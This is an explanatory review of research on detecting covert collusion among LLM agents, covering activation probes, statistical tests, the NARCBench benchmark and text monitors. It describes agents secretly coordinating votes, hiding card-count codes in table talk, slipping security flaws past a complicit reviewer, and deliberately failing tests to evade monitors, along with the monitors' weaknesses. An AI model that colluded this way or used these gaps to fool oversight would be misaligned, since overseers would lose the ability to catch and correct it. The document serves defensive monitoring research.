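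Anwar and colleagues don't need honest messages for comparison, but they use the Sentinel as the baseline instead. A Sentinel that is too different from the receiver may do poorly on ordinary text and cause false alarms, while one that is too similar may be able to decode the messages. When they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, the gap was smaller with Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with ones based on GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family could partly read the cipher. Anwar and colleagues reply that any definition of hidden information needs a reference point. For human oversight of AI, they suggest using people, or models with a similar level of understanding.

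Mistakes in the analysis can also hide collusion. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) applied statistical tests to the public wiki that OpenAI's agents had used. Every unexplained zero was caused by a bug in the researchers' own software, and fixing the bugs changed the result.

### A single harmful act

Most of these methods look for patterns over many events, but a colluding group may need to act only once. If the receiver from the earlier example makes one correct choice, the auditor learns very little, because the Sentinel would have been right 55% of the time. To distinguish an 80% success rate from a 55% one with 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the auditor would need roughly 70 trials with each reader.

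An auditor who can rerun the receiver doesn't have to wait for 70 real attacks, because they can test one suspicious message repeatedly in a safe environment. But the test must include the situation in which the receiver would use the message. If the receiver is waiting for an event next month, a test that ends today will find no gap. Anwar and colleagues consider this the main security weakness of their method. They also prove that the gap can be exactly zero if the test leaves out a fact that the receiver needs to use the message.

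In reply, they recommend making tests as similar to real use as possible and running many of them, each aimed at a specific danger. Adding a test never makes it easier to escape all of them. But they prove that for any finite list of tests, some hidden message would produce no gap on any of them.

A receiver that recognises the test could also fail on purpose to make the gap disappear. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would look suspicious. It would have to do about as well as the Sentinel, whose ability it may not know. The auditor could also keep the Sentinel's identity secret or use several Sentinels. They did not test a receiver that was trying to fail, so it is unclear how well these precautions would work.

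## Can collusion be detected in the models' internal activity?

An agent that fails a test on purpose must still work out which answer to avoid, and it does so in its activations. A monitor that reads activations may therefore find collusion that leaves no sign in the agents' messages or behaviour.

Developers have a growing reason to look for collusion in models' internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers worry about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning.

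Rose and colleagues have developed the most detailed method for groups of agents. Their framework, HELIOS, uses a probe to score each agent and combines the scores into one verdict on the group. They tested it on NARCBench, a set of collusion tasks they built.

### Scoring one agent

To train a probe, researchers need examples of agents that they know to be colluding or honest. Rose and colleagues used committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to steer a vote. They trained the probe in four steps:

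1. Record the activations at the end of each agent's public messages, in layers near the middle of the model.
2. Rescale each number so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the examples.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents.
4. Score any new agent by multiplying its rescaled activations by the weights and adding up the results.

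If **z** is the list of rescaled activations and **d** the list of weights, the score is

*s* = **z** · **d** = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

For a toy model with activations 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0, the score is 1.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.2. Qwen3-32B, one of the four open models in the study, has 5,120 activations in each layer rather than three.

The training set was small. The researchers discarded 14 of the 50 colluding committees because the two colluders had not both voted as instructed or had shown no sign of coordinating. That left 36 committees, or 144 agents. Probes built from small neural networks did worse than logistic regression on new tasks for all four models, perhaps because a flexible probe can easily learn irrelevant details from so few examples.

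Even a simple probe can learn a shortcut: if colluders always spoke more forcefully, it might only detect forceful language. The researchers therefore gave some honest agents an aggressive manner, and varied the agents' names and the option that the colluders favoured. They also trained a control probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, which failed as expected. But only the colluders had instructions to collude, and Mohsin and Rahman find that such probes mostly detect the instruction rather than a decision to follow it.

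### Turning the scores into one alarm

The monitor now has a score for each agent but needs a verdict on the group. HELIOS treats this as a choice between two hypotheses:

- *H*₀: no group of two or more agents is colluding.
- *H*₁: some group of two or more agents is colluding, but the monitor doesn't know which.

If *H*₁ specified the group and exactly how collusion changes its members' scores, the best test would be the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the observed scores under *H*₁ by their probability under *H*₀. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has higher recall.

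In practice *H*₁ covers many possible groups and many possible changes in their scores. The generalised likelihood-ratio test gives each hypothesis its best case:

Λ = max *p*(scores | group *G* colludes, effect δ, baseline μ) / max *p*(scores | nobody colludes, baseline μ).

The maximum in the numerator is over all the groups, effects and baselines that the monitor considers possible, and the maximum in the denominator is over the baselines only. The monitor raises an alarm if Λ exceeds a threshold.

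Rose and colleagues derive two rules from this test, assuming that the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If collusion raises only one member's score and the monitor already knows the baseline, the test reduces to looking at the highest single score, a rule they call Peak Suspicion.

If collusion raises every member's score by the same amount, the test compares the suspected group with everyone else. For a group of *k* agents out of *n*, with a gap *D* between the average scores inside and outside the group,

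ln Λ = *k*(*n* − *k*)*D*² / (2*n*σ²).

For any *k*, the most suspicious group always consists of the *k* highest scorers, so the monitor doesn't need to check other groups of that size. NARCBench's main tasks have two colluders among four agents, so the second rule, Deception Split, is the average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two.

If the monitor doesn't know how many agents are colluding, it can compare groups of different sizes with a scan statistic:

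*S*(*C*) = (mean inside *C* − mean outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|not *C*|).

Here *C* is the suspected group, |*C*| is the number of agents in it and |not *C*| is the number outside it. Averages of fewer scores fluctuate more, and the denominator corrects for this. The statistic ranks groups in the same order as the formula above, because ln Λ = *S*²/(2σ²) when the suspected group has the higher average.

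Suppose five agents have scores of 0.2, 3.1, −0.1, 2.7 and 0.4.

| Suspected group | Mean inside | Mean outside | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top agent alone | 3.10 | 0.80 | 2.06 |
| Top two | 2.90 | 0.17 | 2.99 |
| Top three | 2.07 | 0.05 | 2.21 |
| Top four | 1.60 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

The pair of agents with 3.1 and 2.7 stands out most. The top agent alone gets a lower value because the agent with 2.7 then counts as honest and raises the average of the agents outside the group. HELIOS requires at least two colluders, so it would not consider the first row.

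A value of 2.99 is less conclusive than it looks because the monitor picked the most suspicious of 25 possible groups of two, three or four agents. If σ is 1, an honest pair that the monitor had suspected in advance would reach 2.99 only about once in 700 tries, but the chance that at least one of the 25 groups reaches it by luck could be as high as 3.4%. That may be too high for an operator with a 1% false-alarm limit.

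The comparison also needs some honest agents. If all five agents colluded and their scores rose equally, the gaps between them would stay the same and *S* would not change. Peak Suspicion could still raise an alarm because it uses a known baseline, but only if the operator has estimated that baseline correctly.

### Why no rule is best for every group

The best rule for combining the agents' scores depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's activations reveal it. In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, honest scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One monitor uses the highest score and another uses the average, each with a 1% false-alarm rate.

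| Effect of collusion | Recall, highest score | Recall, average score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's score rises by 5 | 90% | 3% |
| Fifty agents' scores rise by 0.8 each | 9% | 95% |

The average score hardly changes when only one agent out of 100 changes. The highest score works poorly when no single agent looks very unusual. An operator who doesn't know which case to expect can't choose the better rule in advance, and Rose and colleagues note that no known test is the most powerful in all cases.

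They therefore also tried three rules that don't follow from the likelihood-ratio test:

- The Asymmetry Probe trains a classifier on four summaries of the scores: their average, variance, range and Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation lines up the agents' activations from the most to the least suspicious agent and trains a classifier on the whole set.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

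Activation Alignment might detect agents that process a conversation differently because they are hiding or reading a code, even if none of them looks deceptive individually.

### The three parts of NARCBench

The first part, Core, contains the committees that provide the training data. Its 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine, finance and the military. In one, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients receives a liver. Two members know that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and they privately agree on how to argue for that patient. All four members then discuss the case for three rounds and vote. The researchers also ran each scenario with four honest agents.

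The second part, Transfer, tests whether a detector trained on committees works on other kinds of teamwork. It has six tasks with six scenarios each, and several of the tasks resemble harmful plans split among agents. In the code-review task, one agent submits a program with a deliberate security flaw, and its partner writes a thorough-looking review that mentions only cosmetic problems. In the stock-picking task, one analyst praises a company while another criticises its competitors. The other tasks involve a software release, a shared knowledge base, a research report and a news story.

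The third part, Stego, is a blackjack game with four players. One colluder counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner whether the remaining deck favours the players. The partner then bets more or sits out. The pair invents a new code before each of the 20 games. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the cards were unfavourable. The film *21* inspired the task, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026).

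### Results by model and task

Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model on Core and applied it to the other two parts without retraining. For Core, they tested on fields they had left out of the training data. The table gives the AUROC of one rule, Deception Split.

| Task | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes (Core) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
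| Code review | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| News story | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.73 | – |
| Stock picking | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 | – |
| Research report | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Software release | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Knowledge base | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | – |
| Blackjack (Stego) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

GPT-OSS has no results for three tasks because it either refused to collude or did not collude clearly enough to pass the researchers' checks.

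On blackjack, the best rule for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. For GPT-OSS, the best rule was Activation Alignment at 0.99, while Deception Split did worse than guessing. The average over all five rules was 1.00 for Llama and Qwen, 0.92 for DeepSeek and 0.71 for GPT-OSS. On the Transfer tasks, the averages ranged from 0.87 for Llama to 0.64 for GPT-OSS. An operator has to choose a rule before knowing which will work, so these averages are a better guide to expected performance than the best result.

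Activation Alignment would not be a safe choice for every task. It scored only 0.28 on Qwen's software releases, so it usually ranked honest groups as more suspicious than colluding ones. Collusion seems to make agents' activations more alike in some tasks and less alike in others.

The samples were also small. Each Transfer task had at most six colluding and six honest runs per model, so a single unusual run could change the AUROC considerably. On blackjack, Activation Alignment separated Llama's colluding and honest games perfectly, but there were only 20 honest games. A detector that wrongly flags 14% of honest games in the long run would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 20.

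### Comparing probes with text monitors

Rose and colleagues also asked language models to read the table talk and identify the blackjack games that involved collusion. They varied how much information the models had about what to look for.

| Judge | What it received | Colluding games caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
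| Qwen3-32B | The description and card-counting examples | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from the committees | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the committees | 11 | 0 |

Claude scored perfectly when it knew the kind of scheme and had seen examples, though the examples didn't include the codes used in the test games. A real operator would often lack this information. The probes were trained only on committees, so the fairest comparison is with Claude's last result, 11 out of 20. Even in that comparison the probes had an advantage, because an agent's activations depend on its private instructions, which Claude never saw. A more capable judge than Claude Sonnet 5 might also narrow the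 gap.

The players' bets were another possible clue. The correlation between the partner's bets and the card count averaged 0.42, compared with roughly zero for the other players. But it exceeded 0.5 in only 11 of the 20 games, and in one game it was −0.88, meaning the partner tended to bet more when the cards were unfavourable. The researchers found that in the games with weak correlations, the pairs were trying to use their codes but doing it badly. A monitor that looked only for successful coordination would have missed many of these attempts, but the best probes detected nearly all of them.

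### Larger groups and repeated checks

Collusion can be harder to detect in larger groups. The researchers repeated the Transfer and blackjack tests with eight Qwen agents. With two colluders, Deception Split's average AUROC on the Transfer tasks was 0.58, compared with 0.88 for groups of four. The best rule, Sorted Concatenation, reached 0.64. One likely reason is that a larger group has more honest agents that might look suspicious by chance. On blackjack, all five rules still scored at or very near 1.00.

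Collecting evidence over several rounds could help. On the varied Transfer tasks, the best rule had caught only 38% of Llama's colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm limit. Rose and colleagues propose a method that works like a series of bets, though they have not yet tested it at scale. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each round by

*F*(*p*) = (1 − *p* + *p* ln *p*) / [*p*(ln *p*)²],

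where *p* is the share of honest rounds that look at least as suspicious. If *p* is 0.01, the stake grows about 4.5 times. If *p* is 0.5, it shrinks to 0.64 of its previous value. With a 1% false-alarm limit, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100. Three consecutive rounds with *p* = 0.01 bring it to about 88, and a fourth brings it to nearly 400.

An honest group has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often the monitor checks. Repeating an ordinary test with the same 1% limit doesn't give this protection, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. The disadvantage is a delay, since a test planned for a single round would have raised the alarm after the first round with *p* = 0.01. The guarantee also depends on accurate values of *p*, so the operator needs to know how often honest agents look suspicious.

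### Collusion that nobody instructed

In NARCBench, the researchers tell the colluders to collude. Deployed agents may start colluding without being told to, and the probes have been much less successful at detecting this.

Rose and colleagues tested them in an environment designed by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang. Two agents review each other's work over ten rounds, but a software bug prevents them from sending enough information for a proper check. They sometimes approve the work anyway, which the researchers counted as collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Only two of those rounds contained any written reasoning about colluding, so a text monitor would have found little evidence of it.

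| Rule | AUROC, two reviewers |
|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 |

Of the five rules, the three that use only the probe's scores did no better than guessing, while the two that use the full activations did better. The probe may have learned features of instructed collusion that are missing when agents collude without being told to. Another explanation is that many of the 229 rounds were not collusion. An agent that approves work it can't check may just have poor judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from collusion.

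They also tried to recreate part of the Hugging Face incident, with agents that could find a request for help on a message board and post a solution. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted one. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers trained the probes on Qwen and applied them to GPT-OSS-120B by cutting Qwen's longer list of activations to match the length of GPT-OSS-120B's. The same position in the two lists may represent different things, so even a high score would have been hard to interpret.

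### Agents that know about the test

Agents might change their activations if they are told or infer that someone is testing them. Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) address evaluation awareness and the monitoring of groups in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*. Rose and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they told all the Qwen agents that they were under evaluation, and the agents still colluded.

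| Rule | AUROC, agents not told | AUROC, agents told |
|---|---|---|
| Deception Split | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Four rules did slightly worse and one did better when the agents knew they were being evaluated, so the probes still worked. This was a mild challenge, because the agents did not know that a monitor was reading their activations and had not been trained to evade one. A model that learned to keep its activations inconspicuous could be much harder to detect.

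### Finding collusion without labelled examples

A probe needs examples of collusion, which usually exist only for schemes that someone has already thought of. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes a detector that does not need such examples. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to output, whether or not it outputs them.

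The lens was first applied to DeepSeek-V4-Flash as it played all the agents in NARCBench. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders in the committees had activations linked to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse, compared with 33 agents given honest instructions. Activations linked to remorse separated the two conditions best, occurring in 51 of the colluders and 3 of the others.

In the blackjack games, the lens also revealed traces of the hidden card count in the receiver's activations. To test whether the receiver used these traces, the researchers swapped the parts of its activations linked to "hot" and "negative", the labels for favourable and unfavourable cards. The receiver then read 57% of the negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed how the receiver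 decoded the message.

Their detector, J-PACT, looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. Let *z*ᵢ be the share of agent *i*'s activations that the lens attributes to a concept. The amount that agents *i* and *j* have in common is *g*ᵢⱼ = √(*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ), and the pair's contrast for that concept is

*r*ᵢⱼ = max{0, *g*ᵢⱼ − [1/(2(*N* − 2))] Σ (*g*ᵢₖ + *g*ⱼₖ)},

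where *N* is the number of agents and the sum runs over every agent *k* outside the pair. Suppose the shares for "conceal" are 0.04, 0.09, 0.01 and 0 for agents A, B, C and D. Then A and B have 0.06 in common. A and C have 0.02, B and C have 0.03, and neither A nor B has anything in common with D. The contrast for A and B is 0.06 − 0.05/4 = 0.0475. J-PACT averages such contrasts over concepts, layers and rounds, and uses the most suspicious pair's result as the score for the group.

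Molinari and Bettineschi compared J-PACT with Rose and colleagues' kind of probe and with a simpler detector that looks for a list of words related to collusion. They used four open models, which read NARCBench's existing transcripts instead of playing the agents. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | Committee votes | Transfer tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labelled examples | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
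| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| List of collusion-related words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

J-PACT did almost as well as the probe on committees and blackjack without any labelled examples, but it was barely better than guessing on the Transfer tasks. It assumes that honest agents have the same role, so that only collusion gives two of them something in common that the others lack. In the Transfer tasks, two honest reviewers may share internal activity related to reviewing that the programmer doesn't have. J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent in these tasks, compared with three in the committees and seven in blackjack.

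With four agents, J-PACT can identify how the group divides into two pairs but not which pair is colluding, because the two honest agents may also share concepts that the colluders lack. It found the correct division in 99% of the runs where it detected collusion.

### Translating activations into text

A probe gives the operator a number but no explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces a readable description instead. One copy of the model under study turns a set of activations into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which encourages the first to include the most important information.

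They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A similar description of a colluding agent might reveal what the agent was planning, which a suspicion score can't show. But the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or understandable descriptions, so a plausible description could be wrong, and investigators need to check it by other methods.

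Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can give an investigator a lead that the agents' messages don't contain, but a clean result does not justify relaxing other controls.

### Access to every agent

All of these group detectors need the activations of every agent they monitor. Oxford Engineering describes the probes as relatively simple to run and light on compute, so access to activations is likely to be a bigger obstacle than compute, especially on marketplaces where agents from several companies interact.

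A monitor can miss a colluding group if it cannot read even one of the agents. If the monitor in the earlier example could not read the agent that scored 2.7, the remaining scores would be 0.2, 3.1, −0.1 and 0.4. The highest value of *S* for a group of two or more would fall from 2.99 to 1.70. The agent that scored 3.1 would still stand out by itself, with an *S* of 2.54, but a rule that requires at least two visible colluders would exclude that result.

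Monitoring is harder when agents run on different models, because their activations are not directly comparable. Each model needs its own probe, and the operator has to make sure that a score of 3 is equally unusual for every model. J-PACT requires every agent in the group to run on the same model.

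## Do these detectors find a decision to collude, or only an instruction?

Only the colluders in NARCBench received an instruction to collude, so a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction rather than a decision to follow it. Such a probe would catch every agent that followed the instruction, but it would also flag agents that refused.

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman published what they believe is the first study to test whether detectors for groups of agents find a decision to collude or only an instruction to do so. They found that the published detectors mostly respond to the instruction. They also identified two other problems that can make a collusion monitor look better than it is, and proposed a check for each.

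### Refusers, honest coordinators and free choosers

The main task reuses NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios. In each, three to eight agents discuss a choice for four rounds and then vote. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders push for the other, called the target. In one scenario, a committee must decide whether a state should repair security holes in its voting software before an election. Two members are instructed to help the governor's office keep the problem quiet. They privately agree on their arguments, and one then tells the committee that trusting the software's vendor is "both technically and operationally prudent".

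What is new is the range of agents that resemble colluders. In each group, the researchers gave some of the agents special instructions.

| Type of agent | What it received | Groups | Groups in which all such agents voted for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluder | An instruction to steer the vote secretly, and a private channel | 1,000 | 41% |
| Refuser | The same instruction and channel, plus a note that it has decided not to take part | 300 | 4% |
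| Honest coordinator | A private channel and an instruction to check the evidence with others | 600 | 2% |
| Open advocate | A preference for the target, which it should mention openly | 150 | 1% |
| Free chooser | The collusion instruction and channel, with the decision left to the agent | 900 | – |

Another 700 groups had no special instructions, and in 150 more the chair openly said that costs favoured the target. The researchers added most of these comparisons after a first version of the benchmark proved too easy. A probe had reached an AUROC of 1.00 on that version, but it also flagged every "colluder" who had no partners.

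A second task consists of 1,476 simulated code reviews. In each, a board decides whether to accept a change that contains a flaw, such as a password written into the program, and the colluders try to get the change approved. The model Qwen3-14B played all the agents in the main experiments.

### Scoring after the vote

If a monitor scores a committee after the vote, it can detect successful collusion from the result. Mohsin and Rahman tried a rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the target, and it reached an AUROC of 0.990 without examining any messages or activations. The rule catches nothing before the vote. Two language models acting as judges also depended heavily on the result, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it.

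The remedy is to score every attempt before the vote, including attempts that later fail. In 588 of the 1,000 colluding groups, the attempt failed because at least one member did not vote for the target. Scoring before the vote also matters in practice, because an alarm that arrives afterward is too late to stop the decision.

Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote, but Rose and colleagues describe the timing inconsistently. In one appendix, they take the activations from the three discussion rounds before the vote. In another, they say they measured at the final recommendation. If the activations come from the discussion, the vote cannot have leaked into them. But because they discarded failed attempts, their committee results don't show how well the probes detect failed attempts.

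### Colluders and refusers look alike

Mohsin and Rahman used NARCBench's method, which compares colluders with honest agents, to train a probe on their own data. The probe could not distinguish colluders from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46) and was little better at distinguishing them from agents that coordinated honestly (0.60). With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught only 6% of collusion attempts before the vote.

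They then trained an improved probe with refusers, honest coordinators and the other lookalikes among its negative examples. This probe caught 86% of attempts at the 1% limit and 70% at a 0.1% limit. It also separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

The refusers' instructions contained an extra note saying that they had declined, so the improved probe could have succeeded just by looking for a collusion instruction without that note. To test this, the researchers ran the same public messages through the model again, after deleting the instruction, the note and all private messages. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three repeats, to 0.75 on code reviews, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. The researchers had decided in advance that a repeat would confirm the result if the AUROC was 0.75 or lower, so only the code reviews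 met the criterion, and only just.

The deletion test can't settle the question by itself. The model computes new activations from the shortened text, so an agent's earlier decision can affect them only through the words that remain. The drop to 0.61 shows that this probe can detect little from the public messages, but it doesn't prove that the original activations contained no trace of the decision. The shortened text was also unlike anything in the probe's training data.

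Other tests, however, support the same conclusion. The improved probe flagged 59% of groups in which the colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. It flagged 90% of groups in which the colluders acted on the instruction and 5% of groups with refusers. Acting on the instruction therefore raised the chance of an alarm, but receiving it without a refusal note was often enough to trigger one. When the probe ran during the discussion, it usually raised the alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived.

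Detectors are usually tested on separating colluders from agents without special instructions, which is easy. A simple classifier did this with an AUROC of 0.883, using only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the group. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.542. A high score on the usual test is therefore weak evidence that a monitor detects anything about collusion.

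Molinari and Bettineschi's comparison of colluders with agents given honest instructions has the same weakness. An instruction to conceal something might produce activations linked to concealment even in an agent that refuses to follow it. Only a test that includes agents that refuse could show whether this happens.

### AcMAS, a detector of compromised agents

Mohsin and Rahman also tested a detector that works differently. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, designed AcMAS to find agents that an attacker has compromised through hidden instructions, misleading tool results or false entries in their memory. It needs no examples of attacks to learn what normal activity looks like. It averages the activations of agents known to be behaving normally, and then measures how far each new agent departs from that average:

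δ = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the agent's activations and the normal average. If the two point in exactly the same direction, δ is 0. Xu and colleagues set the alarm at δ = 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. Across five kinds of test, AcMAS had false-alarm rates of 4 to 7% and recall of 92 to 95%.

The code for AcMAS is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step from the description. They predicted that it would respond to the instruction.

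| Type of agent | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Refusers | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | 76% |
| Agents with no special instructions | 19% |

The similar figures for colluders and refusers confirm the prediction, but they don't necessarily indicate a failure. Xu and colleagues wanted to find compromised agents, and an operator may well want to know that someone has sent an agent a malicious instruction, even if the agent refused. The 76% figure for honest coordinators is harder to defend, because their instruction was harmless.

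The 19% may partly reflect how Mohsin and Rahman set up the test. They chose the threshold that best balanced recall against the share of alarms that were correct, without setting a fixed limit on false alarms. They also seem to have compared agents with a fixed average, whereas Xu and colleagues' original method updates the average after each round when agents work in step. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, removing these updates lowered recall from 95% to 89%. Neither difference explains why refusers and colluders scored so similarly.

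### How much can a reader of the public messages know?

Probes often beat text monitors in tests. Mohsin and Rahman point out that this may be because the messages contain little evidence of collusion, rather than because the text monitors analyze them poorly. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote.

To measure what a reader could learn from the agents' positions, the researchers had Mistral-Small-24B label which option each message supported. Three people independently labelled 60 of the messages, and their majority label matched the model's on 97%. The researchers then gave a classifier every agent's position in every round. With false alarms limited to 1%, the classifier caught 5% of attempts, compared with 86% for the improved probe. On the attempts with no public support for the target, the classifier caught none and the probe caught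 77%.

Mohsin and Rahman treat the 5% as a ceiling, and recommend measuring it before comparing any probe with a text monitor. But the ceiling applies only to monitors that rely on what agents argue for. In the same tests, a classifier based on word frequencies caught 20% of attempts, and Mistral-Small-24B caught 25% when it judged the conversations directly. So the messages must contain evidence apart from the agents' positions, perhaps in their wording or tone. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models, which might find more of this evidence.

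The ceiling also depends on the task. On code reviews, the classifier that used positions caught 36% of attempts. The 57% figure overstates the danger of silent attempts, because most of them fail. Only 19% of the successful attempts on committees involved no public argument for the target.

The improved probe's advantage over the text monitors comes largely from indirect access to the instruction, which they never had. An operator who can read an agent's instructions hardly needs a probe to find a collusion order there. The probe is more useful when the order reaches the agent by a route the operator doesn't see, such as a web page that an attacker has altered.

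### Training a probe on free choices

If all the agents in a comparison have the same instruction, a probe can't separate them by detecting it. The free choosers allow such a comparison. Of these, 1,802 joined the scheme, by voting for the target or agreeing in private, and 560 refused. Mohsin and Rahman trained a "decision probe" to distinguish the refusers from the 674 that had both agreed in private and voted for the target.

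The table compares its AUROC with the improved probe's, and gives another possible explanation for each result.

| Comparison | Improved probe | Decision probe | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, with everything they had read | 1.00 | 0.93 | The refusal note, or refusals in private messages |
| The same, without the instruction or private messages | 0.61 | 0.73 | What the agents wrote in public |
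| Free choosers that joined and free choosers that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 | What the agents wrote in private |

Mohsin and Rahman take the 0.73 as evidence that activations contain the agent's decision. It is better than guessing, but the deletion test still has the limitation that the decision can show only through the public text that remains. The result suggests that choosing to collude subtly changes how an agent writes, and that the decision probe can detect some of this change. It doesn't show that the activations hold a decision that the text doesn't reveal.

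The 0.98 is also ambiguous. The free choosers all had the same instructions, but by the time they wrote in public, they had also read their own private messages. The probe could easily recognise an agent that had just written "I'm in" from that message alone. The researchers found that the probe's worst false alarms were on honest coordinators, and concluded that it detects private agreement more than an intention to deceive.

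The decision probe is still a weak monitor. It caught 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm limit. Adding several kinds of honest group to its training raised this to 45%, although the researchers describe these versions as exploratory. Collecting more choices probably won't help much, since increasing the number of joiners in training from 160 to 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%.

### A goal trained into the weights

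The researchers also reversed the deletion test, in which they had removed agents' instruction to collude. This time they changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, to give agents a collusive goal without any instruction.

They took the replies of colluders who had acted, deleted the instruction those colluders had received, and trained one version of the model on the replies. They trained another version on the replies of honest coordinators. They then placed each version, and the unmodified model, in ten new committee scenarios where all the agents had the same honest instructions. In a pilot, agents with the trained-in goal voted for the target 96% of the time, and agents in the two comparison conditions never did.

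Neither probe was trained on agents of this kind, but both could detect them. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing these agents from the version trained on honest replies.

| Public messages that the probe scored | Improved probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Only those written before any colluder argued for the target in public | 0.991 | 0.891 |
| Only those written before any colluder argued for it in public or in private | 0.970 | 0.668 |

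Two text classifiers reached 0.762 and 0.807 on all the public messages, so the activations contained information that these classifiers could not get from the words. The last row is the hardest test because the agents had not yet supported the target anywhere. It includes only 133 messages from agents with the trained-in goal, and the decision probe's result there could be due to chance.

The probes ranked the agents well but were less useful for raising alarms. At the threshold that had given 1% false alarms in the main tests, the improved probe flagged every group with a trained-in goal. It also flagged 21% of groups with the honestly trained version and 28% of groups with the unmodified model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

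The high AUROC could also have another cause. Colluders' replies may have a recognisable style, which a model trained on them could pick up along with the goal. The version trained on honest replies shows that the probes weren't just detecting extra training, but it doesn't rule out style, because its training text would have sounded different. In earlier work by Boxo and others on single models, probes did little better than guessing at detecting a behaviour trained into the weights. Those probes had learned from more general examples, which might explain the difference, but Mohsin and Rahman did not test this.

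The researchers think the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, whether it came from an instruction or from training. This would explain why the alarm goes off as soon as the instruction arrives, and why colluders who never act still trigger it. To test whether the model uses the pattern the probe detects, they removed it from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. Collusion then succeeded in 26% of groups instead of 41%, while removing a random pattern made no such difference. Adding the pattern to refusers did not make them collude, so it seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it.

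### False alarms when the prompts change

Mohsin and Rahman wrote every special instruction in five ways and always tested the probes on wordings not used in training, to find out whether thresholds still work when prompts change. Honest agents with private instructions scored higher on the new wordings than expected, so thresholds set in the usual way produced too many false alarms.

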